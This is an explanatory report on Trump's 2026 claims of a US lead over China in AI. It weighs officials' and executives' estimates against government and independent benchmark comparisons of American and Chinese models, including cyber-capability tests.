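# Trump's August 2026 claim that the US leads China "by a lot" in AI, and his plan to raise AI with Xi

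## What Trump said at the White House in August 2026

On Wednesday 19 August 2026, President Donald Trump told a group of finance, cryptocurrency and technology executives at the White House that the United States was "way ahead" of China in artificial intelligence (AI). He also said he would probably discuss AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was due to visit on 24 September. The two countries build almost all of the world's most capable AI systems, and both governments treat leadership in the field as a strategic priority. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

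Trump gave no figure for the lead and did not say whether he meant the quality of US AI systems, the number of US chips, or something else. His exact words therefore matter, and at least one news report ran together remarks he made many minutes apart.

### A meeting about finance

The White House held the session to launch the new Innovation Advisory Committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and similar contracts. Washington Examiner's *WATCH LIVE* (2026) put the start at 2:30 p.m. The committee, to which the CFTC had recruited business leaders, met for the first time the next day, 20 August. Its members discussed crypto assets, AI and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of future events, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

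Trump read out the names of his guests. They included two regulators, CFTC chair Michael Selig and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chair Paul Atkins, and Patrick Witt, who advised the White House on digital assets. The executives ran or had founded cryptocurrency firms (Coinbase, Kraken, Ripple, BitGo, Chainlink Labs), the brokerage Robinhood, and the companies behind the two big American stock exchanges, Nasdaq and Intercontinental Exchange. Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss also came; their crypto exchange, Gemini, is unrelated to Google's AI model of the same name. None of the guests he named runs a company that builds leading AI models. Trump said he would see "the AI people" the following week.

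Many of the guests had business with the president's family. Moore (2026), in *Trump Convenes White House Crypto Meeting With His Own Business Partners*, reported that companies at the meeting were partners in Trump's or his son's crypto ventures and had given millions to Trump's political committees. A Chinese retelling of the New York Times story, 凤凰网's *特朗普急着推：国会加把劲，让我们领先中国* (2026), put Trump's crypto income for the previous year at $1.4 billion. The White House and the family's firm, World Liberty Financial, deny any conflict of interest. These ties are more relevant to Trump's remarks on crypto than to those on China and AI.

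### The words and their order

The fullest record is Roll Call's *Remarks* (2026), a timed transcript covering 39 minutes. Trump talks about AI for about four of those minutes.

Trump used the phrase "by a lot" twice, without naming China in either sentence. Just after the first minute, while talking about the many countries that compete with the United States for financial markets, he said, "We're leading in every aspect, including AI, and we're leading by a lot". At the 25-minute mark, when he opened the floor to questions after the executives had spoken, he said "we're leading by a lot with AI". He mentioned China between these two remarks, shortly before the eighth minute. After listing Bitcoin, crypto, prediction markets and AI as fields in which America led, he said that in AI "we're way ahead of number two", which he identified as China. He went on, "I never want to underestimate China,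 but right now we're way ahead".

The Indian news agency IANS published *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026) at 9:05 that evening, Washington time. The story opens with Trump saying that the United States leads China "by a lot", but none of the longer quotations that follow contains those words. The opening combines remarks from two parts of the session. It is a fair paraphrase, since a country that leads everyone by a lot also leads the runner-up by a lot.

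Trump spoke that afternoon of American leads in nearly everything. He said China "would like to break in" to crypto and had failed, and that no other country's economy was close. A remark about AI in such a list deserves less weight than the same remark in a speech on AI policy. American coverage treated it as a side matter. Semafor's *Trump embraces divisive crypto exchange* (2026) led on his friendliness to Hyperliquid, a Singapore trading platform. Some details favor giving the claim more weight. Trump singled out AI, named China as the rival, and limited the claim to the present with the words "right now". A president also sees classified assessments that the public does not, but Trump cited none, and no reporter asked him for the basis of the claim, one of several he has made on the subject.

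On Xi's visit he was brief. "We'll probably be talking about AI and a lot of other things", he said, without indicating whether he wanted limits on the technology, a trade in chips or an exchange of warnings. (The two governments did reach agreements on AI that autumn.)

Immediately after saying "by a lot" a second time, Trump added, "We want to keep it that way." He therefore wanted regulation that would let the companies "continue to lead", and "not regulation that's going to stifle a very important industry", which he thought might be bigger than the internet. He gave no example of either kind of regulation. The only measure he described in any detail was allowing AI companies to build their own power plants, with approvals in two or three weeks, and to feed their surplus electricity into the public grid.

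A questioner asked Trump what he would tell working-class supporters who were wary of AI. Trump answered that AI would bring jobs and medical advances. He said any mayor or governor should want a data centre (a building full of computers that train and run AI) because "the jobs are enormous" and so are the taxes, but he gave no numbers. Selig, in a short speech, repeated someone else's description of computing power as "digital oil".

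### The CLARITY Act

Trump also urged Congress to pass "a fair version of the CLARITY Act", which he said would "keep us ahead of China". The bill concerns crypto trading, not AI. According to Amendment's bill database entry, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, it would divide oversight of digital assets between the SEC and the CFTC based on each asset's nature and stage of development. Trump recommended a crypto bill on the same grounds, a lead over China, which is another reason not to read his remark about AI as a measurement.

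Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, told the room that the Senate would vote on 15 September and that he hoped for more than 60 votes. The motion failed 49 to 50, with all the Democrats and four Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). One dispute was over a clause Democrats wanted that would bar public officials, including the president, from selling digital currencies. The vote was only on whether to take up the bill, so it stayed pending, EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reported in October. Selig had said on 20 August that if the bill did not advance, he would have his staff propose rules under the CFTC's existing powers, according to Cooley. By 3 December Witt, who had left the White House, put the chance of reviving even parts of the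 bill below 50%, according to Basis Desk's *Patrick Witt* (2026), which is a weak source because it is an AI-written news item.

### Models, compute and export controls

A few terms recur in every attempt to compare the two countries.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the program that uses them to answer questions. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds in enormous amounts of text and other data, and the computer compares each of the model's predictions with what actually came next, then adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Further rounds of training reward useful answers and working solutions. After release, the weights normally don't change as people use the model.

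A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. An unchanged model can drop off the frontier within a year because others have passed it.

The leading American companies keep their best AI models closed, holding the weights on their own computers and selling access to the answers. Chinese developers release many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone with sufficiently powerful machines can download, run and alter. This complicates any claim that one country leads, because developers in each can make use of the other's models. An American start-up can build its product on Chinese weights. A Chinese developer cannot copy the weights of a closed American model, but it can train its own model on the American model's answers, a technique called distillation, and so acquire some of the same abilities at lower cost.

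*Compute* means computing power for training and running AI. Analysts count it in chips, in arithmetic operations or in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and can convert one unit into another. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed out of them in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a training run of that length takes

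100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

With chips half as fast, the developer needs twice as many chips or twice as much time, so a chip count is of little use without knowing the type of chip. Answering users takes compute as well as training, so a company with a popular model and too few chips has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model.

*Export controls* here are US rules that require a licence for, or forbid, the sale of certain chips and chipmaking tools to China. Limits on finished chips reduce what Chinese companies can buy now, and limits on the tools slow the growth of a Chinese industry that could make replacements. Chips are more practical to control than ideas or software because advanced chips are physical objects that only a handful of factories can make, while published methods cross borders at once and anyone can copy a file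 of model weights.

### Four meanings of "ahead"

IANS said the two countries compete in advanced semiconductors, computing infrastructure, energy supply and specialised talent, which are all inputs to AI. Trump could equally have been referring to the AI systems built with them, and his claim would need different evidence in each case.

Most people probably take a country's lead in AI to mean that it has better models. The usual measure is the lag, which is the time between one country's best model first reaching a given test score and the other's matching it. If an American model first scores 70% in January and a Chinese one first scores 70% in July, the lag is six months. Time is a better unit than points because ten points can be easy to gain on one part of a scale and very hard on another. But the same lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks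 that models can complete doubles every four months, the leader's models can complete tasks about 2.8 times (2^(6/4)) as long as those of a country six months behind. If it doubles once a year, they can complete tasks only about 1.4 times as long.

A Chinese lag of many months would support Trump's claim, provided it appeared across many kinds of test, including new ones that no developer could have prepared for, and was not shrinking fast. On this reading, a Chinese model that equalled the best American one on the day of its release would refute the claim. In all such comparisons, outsiders can test only the models companies let them use, so if American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, public scores understate the American lead.

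He might instead have meant **more compute**. Checking this would require converting each country's AI chips into a common unit and adding them up. A US total several times China's would support "by a lot", and rough parity would refute it. If China's total were growing fast enough to catch up soon, the claim would be true only for now. Some chips are hard to assign to a country. An American company may own a data centre in the Gulf, and a Chinese company may rent American chips in Southeast Asia, so counting by location and counting by owner can give different totals. The comparison should also include electricity, since chips need power to run. Trump's comments on power plants were the only part of his AI remarks that pointed towards something countable in this way.

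**Wider use** can mean how much a country's own people and firms use AI, which surveys can estimate, or how much of the world's AI work runs on that country's models, which can be judged from traffic, sales and downloads. Trump would be right on this reading if Americans had adopted AI much more widely than the Chinese, or if American models handled most of the work in third countries. He would be wrong if the Chinese figures matched or exceeded the American ones. The provider of a closed model can count every request, but the developer of an open-weight model can't count requests made on private machines after the download. Any count of requests is therefore likely to miss more of the Chinese models' use than of the American models'.

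The last reading is **control of the supply chain**, meaning which country can cut off the other. Nvidia designs its chips in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. American control therefore depends partly on allies' cooperation and partly on US rules that apply to foreign goods made with American technology. Trump's claim would be stronger if Chinese developers were short of chips they were willing to pay for, and if chips made in China were too few or too slow to fill the gap. A Chinese frontier model trained entirely on chips designed and made in China, in factories that no longer needed foreign tools, would count heavily against his claim. Proof that China could halt American production by withholding something would also count heavily against it. Refined rare earths are the obvious candidate, since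 most refining takes place in China.

These readings also work on different timescales. A chip factory takes years to build, a data centre ordered this year affects the models of the next year or two, and a model's scores describe its performance on the day of the test. A country could therefore have a narrow lead in models and a wide one in compute at the same time. An optimist in Washington would conclude that the lead in models was about to grow. A sceptic would answer that Chinese developers must be getting more out of each chip, or learning a good deal from American models, and that extra compute helps less than it seems to. Trump's "right now" fits models and use best, because they describe the present, while compute and the supply chain are better guides to how long a lead might last. He set no threshold for "by a lot". Evidence can show who is ahead on each reading, but whether a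 gap of six months, for example, is a lot depends on what someone plans to do with the time.

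## What officials, company leaders and the public say about the gap

Trump said at least ten times between March and September 2026 that the US was ahead of China in AI, and many other people with a stake in AI have given their own estimates. Their statements are good evidence if they were in a position to know and would have said something different had the facts been different. Few of the speakers below meet both conditions.

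### Trump's statements from March to September

Trump had been saying for months before August that the United States led in AI "by a lot". At a White House roundtable on 4 March, he said the country was "leading the world in AI by a lot", according to IANS's *Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* (2026). The roundtable was held for the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which large technology companies promised to pay for the power their data centres need. On 4 May, at a small-business event, he said "We're leading China in AI" and that he would see Xi in two weeks, Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026) reported. In June he used the phrase "by a lot" again when asked about a planned meeting with AI executives, according to South Asian Daily's *Trump To Meet Leading AI CEOs* (2026).

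In early July, Trump told CNBC that the US was "substantially number one" in AI and credited his decision to let AI companies build their own power plants. Without that idea, he said, "we would be in last place", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). He made the same argument at greater length on 23 July at the Environmental Protection Agency, where governors and electricity companies joined the pledge. He said twice in that speech that the US was ahead "by a lot" and once called it "a nice lead", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026).

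Four days later, a reporter aboard Air Force One asked Trump whether China was stealing American intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just said that the administration would look into whether Chinese developers were distilling American models. Trump replied that each country was looking at the other, "but we're leading now, China, substantially in AI" (Roll Call, *Press Gaggle*, 2026). He did not say whether he thought China was stealing.

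Trump said "by a lot" again in an interview with his former lawyer Michael Cohen, which came out some time after the July speech. He listed the AI lead among several successes, after the revival of the medical and car industries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. The August meeting with finance and crypto executives followed. On 2 September he told travel industry executives that the country was leading China "very substantially", according to IANS's *US 'very substantially' leading China in AI* (2026). A G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, whose guests included the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI, ended the same day.

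Trump made the last statement in the series on 13 September at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. A day earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Asked whether it should slow down, Trump said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

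Trump did not put a number on the lead in any of these statements, whether in months, test scores or chips. He gave numbers only for other things, saying that AI would need double the country's present electricity and that the United States would make 40 to 60% of the world's chips by about the time he left office.

Trump's wording also changed little with events. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it says performs about as well as the best American models. Trump said "by a lot" in June, before the release, and again a week after it, and he may have been right both times. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview published on 31 July by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the council's Chris McGuire answered Moonshot's claim by pointing to a joint assessment by the US and British governments. Trump could have cited that assessment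 at the August meeting, but he did not mention it.

The new power plants, the one reason Trump gave for the US lead, are weak support for the claim that it already exists and at best a reason to expect it to last. He said in July that many of the new plants and factories would open over the next two years, so those plants cannot have helped train models that have already been released. He also said that the Chinese ordinarily have no trouble building electricity supply, which would make it a Chinese strength too. On AI's demand for power, he said that "nobody's ever explained to me why it's so much electricity".

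Trump had much to gain politically from the claim. Fortune (2026) described the building of data centres as "a lightning rod of controversy before the midterm elections", with voters worried about their electricity bills. Trump kept supporting data centres while politicians in both parties backed away from them, according to Superville and Tang. In the July speech he said that foreign countries were paying for propaganda against data centres, and that the "radical left" would "surrender the AI race to China". This argument requires a US lead that is large enough to boast about but that his opponents could still lose. None of these ten statements relies on the intelligence that a president sees.

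### Estimates from Washington and the American industry

Senior Republicans sounded less comfortable. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of not losing "our edge". Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks worried in June that China was eroding the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*). These remarks are consistent with a real American lead, but they are mostly about the consequences of losing it, and a politician could make them whether the lead was three months or three years.

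Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026 that the United States had "a material lead at the frontier" of about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He credited the lead mainly to better access to advanced chips. He said China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but smuggling and the use of chips abroad over the internet bring its effective share closer to 40%. Sullivan had seen the intelligence until January 2025, 21 months before he spoke, and AI changes a lot in that time. He also has a reason to favour the explanation by chips, because the Biden administration introduced the broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. He had much less reason to skew the six-month figure in either direction, because a critic of Trump might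 prefer a smaller lead and a defender of the controls a larger one.

On the same stage, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on American technological competitiveness, agreed that the United States was ahead on frontier models. But he called the race increasingly "neck and neck", mostly because of how China spreads technology. He said China takes a technology, builds it at home and sells it cheaply around the world, as it did with solar panels and drones. He wants Washington to work more aggressively with allies on a common set of technologies, a case that is easier to make if the race is close.

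Others had given similar estimates before Sullivan. In June 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said China was perhaps three to six months behind, not years, while warning that heavy regulation of American AI would let China take the market. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese companies had yet to show they could advance beyond the frontier themselves. Unlike most outsiders, Hassabis knows what his own company's unreleased models can do, but he can see Chinese models only after their release.

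Anthropic said its Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. In July 2026 it asked for tighter export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The company can inspect the traffic to its own models, so it is well placed to notice someone harvesting their answers, but it can less easily judge how much those answers helped. It would also gain commercially from controls that slowed its competitors.

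Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips in China. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, citing cheaper energy and lighter rules there. The company soon issued a softer statement in which he described China as nanoseconds behind. Neither remark is a measurement of the gap. Huang knows a great deal about demand for chips and Chinese engineers' skill with them, but he had been arguing for some time that export controls deprived Nvidia of a market without stopping China.

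The public is less able to judge the gap than officials or company leaders are. Few people have used the best models from both countries, so a poll on which country leads would largely measure how widely statements like Trump's had spread. Voters know more about their own electricity bills, which have featured more in American political debate than the size of the gap.

### What Chinese speakers say

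Some of the frankest statements of an American lead have come from China. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American companies had far more compute and could use much of it for research, while his own team used most of its supply to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, said at the same event that the gap might even be widening. Both men knew their own models and budgets, and their admissions are more believable because admitting weakness hurts a developer's prestige somewhat. However, claiming a shortage of compute can also help a developer get more of it from the state or investors.

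Before Xi's visit, by contrast, Chinese state outlets and commentators thought the Trump administration had sought talks on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed especially to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, wrote on 26 July that Chinese models were now "going toe-to-toe" with those of Anthropic and OpenAI and that "The United States' panic makes sense."

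Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in May, two months before the Shanghai conference, so the partnerships might have hurried Washington into formal talks but can't have been what first put AI on the agenda. The same Global Times commentary also describes Washington as trying to hold on to its window of advantage for as long as possible, which concedes that the US has an advantage. State media have a clear interest in saying that export controls have failed to hold China back, because that would mean Washington may as well lift them, and in portraying the US as afraid, because readers at home like to hear it.

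Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, called Trump's approach to the talks a tactical move before the midterm elections and expected only "toothless" clauses on risk. Neither he nor Global Times had special access to the White House's reasons. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June that China's advantage lay in its many factories and industries that could put AI to work, and "was never about building the largest model." That could be true even if Trump was right about models.

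### How "months" and "years" can both be right

Sacks and Sullivan were estimating how far China lags behind the US, while Lin was estimating whether China would overtake it. The two numbers can differ greatly because the US keeps advancing.

Suppose China is six months behind, and that in each month its developers cover *r* months' worth of American progress. The gap then shrinks by *r* − 1 months every month, so catching up takes

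6 / (*r* − 1) months.

If Chinese developers are six months behind and move 50% faster than the Americans (*r* = 1.5), they catch up in a year. If they move only 10% faster (*r* = 1.1), they need five years, and at the same speed they stay six months behind. Someone who says "six months" and someone who says "five years at least" may therefore agree, if the first means the current gap and the second means the time needed to close it. Bajraktari's "neck and neck" and Sullivan's "material lead" may also be closer than they sound, if Bajraktari was thinking mainly of how fast each side is moving and Sullivan of who is ahead now.

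Estimates of the gap also depend on which models are compared. If a Chinese company's public model trails an American one by six months, an American executive with a stronger model three months from release could call the gap nine months, provided the Chinese company has no stronger unreleased model of its own. Someone thinking of chip factories will naturally measure the gap in years. Zhu would put China ahead by counting the factories where AI can be used.

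## Tests that compare American and Chinese models

Sullivan put the American lead at about six months, and Sacks put it at three to six. Researchers who gave both countries' models the same tasks found similar gaps. In the second half of 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as American models that were two to seven months older. Most of the variation in that range comes from the choice of tasks.

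Researchers compare the models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions in physics or mathematics. In others, the model acts as an agent, using software tools over many steps to, for example, repair a fault in a real program or break into a practice network. Each benchmark tests only a few skills and soon becomes too easy, so most evaluators combine several into a single score.

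### How to calculate a lag

China's lag on a given date is the number of months between that date and the day an American model first reached the best score any Chinese model had achieved by then.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale by combining many benchmarks. On 1 December 2025 the best Chinese score in Epoch's table was 145.28, by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Epoch counts scores within one point of each other as equal, so an American model needed more than 146.28 to be ahead. OpenAI's o3 was the first to get there, with 146.76, on 16 April 2025. The lag was therefore

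1 December 2025 − 16 April 2025 = 229 days, or about 7.5 months.

The best American score had by then risen to 153.99, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The lag depends on the day it is measured. Another Alibaba model had already scored 145.26 in July, so Chinese developers had barely raised their best score in four months, and the lag had grown by a day every day. The lag drops abruptly when a better Chinese model comes out, so a measurement taken that day is about as short as it will get, and an average over many days is fairer. Epoch's average from 2023 to 2025 was seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. The high came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

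The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Alibaba's July model ran from 141.93 to 148.42. Holding the American scores fixed and treating that model as China's best gives a lag on 1 December of about eight months at the bottom of the interval and about four at the top. A difference of a month or two between published lags therefore means little.

### The US government's evaluations

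The most detailed comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI staff download the weights of Chinese models, run them on rented servers, and give every model the same budget for a given task.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results it used a method from exam research called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

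p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

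CAISI put DeepSeek V4's lag at eight months because the model's closest match in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about that much earlier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, V4 was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both about two months old.

CAISI's table shows that the choice of benchmarks can make that much difference. DeepSeek V4 averaged 96% and GPT-5.5 averaged 98% on three mathematics competitions. DeepSeek V4 averaged 41% and GPT-5.5 averaged 76% on three other tests: abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond), and rewriting programs in a different programming language (PortBench).

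One possible reason is tuning. If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark, or the benchmark's questions get into the training data, the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. Both are harder with PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and with the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which few outsiders have seen. But tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 did just as badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. The mathematics tests are also too easy for current models to reveal a large gap. DeepSeek V4 probably had a real weakness in long or unfamiliar tasks, which its maker's list of benchmarks mostly missed. American developers have the same reasons to tune their models and pick flattering tests.

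CAISI has an interest too, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips, and a lasting Chinese lag helps to justify them. NIST published the centre's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, under the headline *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before it saw any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reports results that favour China. The 2026 evaluation found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 one had found DeepSeek behind on cost.

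CAISI next tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (Tang Jie's company, formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker there than the older Opus 4.6.

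Several companies have held the lead among Chinese models. In November 2025 CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model. DeepSeek took the lead in April 2026, Z.ai probably took it in June, and Moonshot probably regained it in July with Kimi K3. Trouble at any one of these companies would therefore not put China much further behind the US.

### Gaps measured in percentages

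Other published figures give the gap as a percentage and make it look small. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index, shortly before CAISI published its eight-month estimate. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

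None of these contradicts a lag of many months, because the size of a percentage gap depends as much on how hard the tests are as on the models. In CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4, the same two models were two percentage points apart in mathematics and 35 apart in the three harder tests. Bloomberg's series still suggests that Chinese models were catching up on whatever it measures, because the gap fell from 10–15% to 6% within a year.

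### Cybersecurity

Evaluators have measured the lag in hacking ability more often than in most other fields, because a model that finds and exploits software flaws is dangerous if attackers can use it. A developer that releases a model's weights can't withdraw them or monitor their use, so defenders want to know how soon an open-weight model will match today's best closed one.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from what a technically minded beginner could do to what requires an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines,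 where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

From these results, the institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the network attacks because it has few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underrates the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

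Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together within a week. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cited their joint assessment when he answered Moonshot's claims. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the same simulated network. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

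The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* put the average of the leading American models at 76.2%. The most serious result on this test is running the attacker's own code on the target machine. Kimi K3 did this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did it for 20 on average.

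These differences are large, but the institutes called their results preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. By the company's own figures, it scored 84.5 to 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one cyber test, but 54.4 to 78.0 on another, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The apparent gap between the Chinese and American models therefore depends on the test. Epoch combined several cyber tests into one index and found on 16 October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, was six to seven months behind closed models (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

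CAISI and its British counterpart tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do. Ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on, and those versions may refuse to write an attack. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 attempted the exploit tasks in their released versions. The results fairly compare what each country's developers can build, but they overstate the American advantage in what the public can do with the models.

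They also leave out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could make more than 40 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model, which matters when it is easy to tell which attempt worked.

### Kimi K3 and the general indexes

Kimi K3 came much closer to the American models on broad tests of useful work than in hacking. In July, an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combined nine evaluations. Kimi K3 scored 57, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

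These scores give a rough estimate of the lag. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so on this index Kimi K3 was at least five weeks behind when Moonshot announced it and at least ten weeks behind when Trump spoke on 19 August. GLM-5.3 did not shorten the lag, since it effectively tied with Kimi K3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called Moonshot's model a true frontier model and predicted it would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek got close by quickly copying a new idea, models that reason at length before answering. Moonshot relied on better data, methods and engineering on a very large model, which is a more repeatable way to stay close.

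Moonshot's own results were less favorable than its claims. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Companies choose which results to publish, so failing to beat Fable 5, the best American model, on the other 23 is good evidence that Kimi K3 was behind it.

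Chinese models have led narrower rankings. In June, GLM-5.2 topped a world ranking for coding agents, according to ChinaTechNews. Kimi K3 came first in a contest for designing web pages and other user interfaces. The US was therefore not "way ahead" in every kind of work, though no Chinese model had led a broad index.

In November Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Anthropic was therefore the only American company with a model that scored higher than Moonshot's. Artificial Analysis had revised its index in October, so these scores are not comparable with July's.

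In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

Raschka compared open models with closed ones, as did Epoch and UK AISI in their cyber estimates. News reports often treat such figures as the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps are usually close, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, but they can differ. If a Chinese company had a closed model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's lag would be shorter than three months. It could not be longer on the same scores, since a country's best model is at least as good as its best open model. Moonshot first sold Kimi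 K3.1 Pro as a service and promised to release the weights later, as Willison (2026) noted, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety tests. Dating those models from the release of their weights therefore slightly overstates China's lag.

Ergo's six-month figure shows the difference most clearly. Trump's claim holds for the best models overall, but China is ahead in open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) complained that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted, though it attributed much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models.

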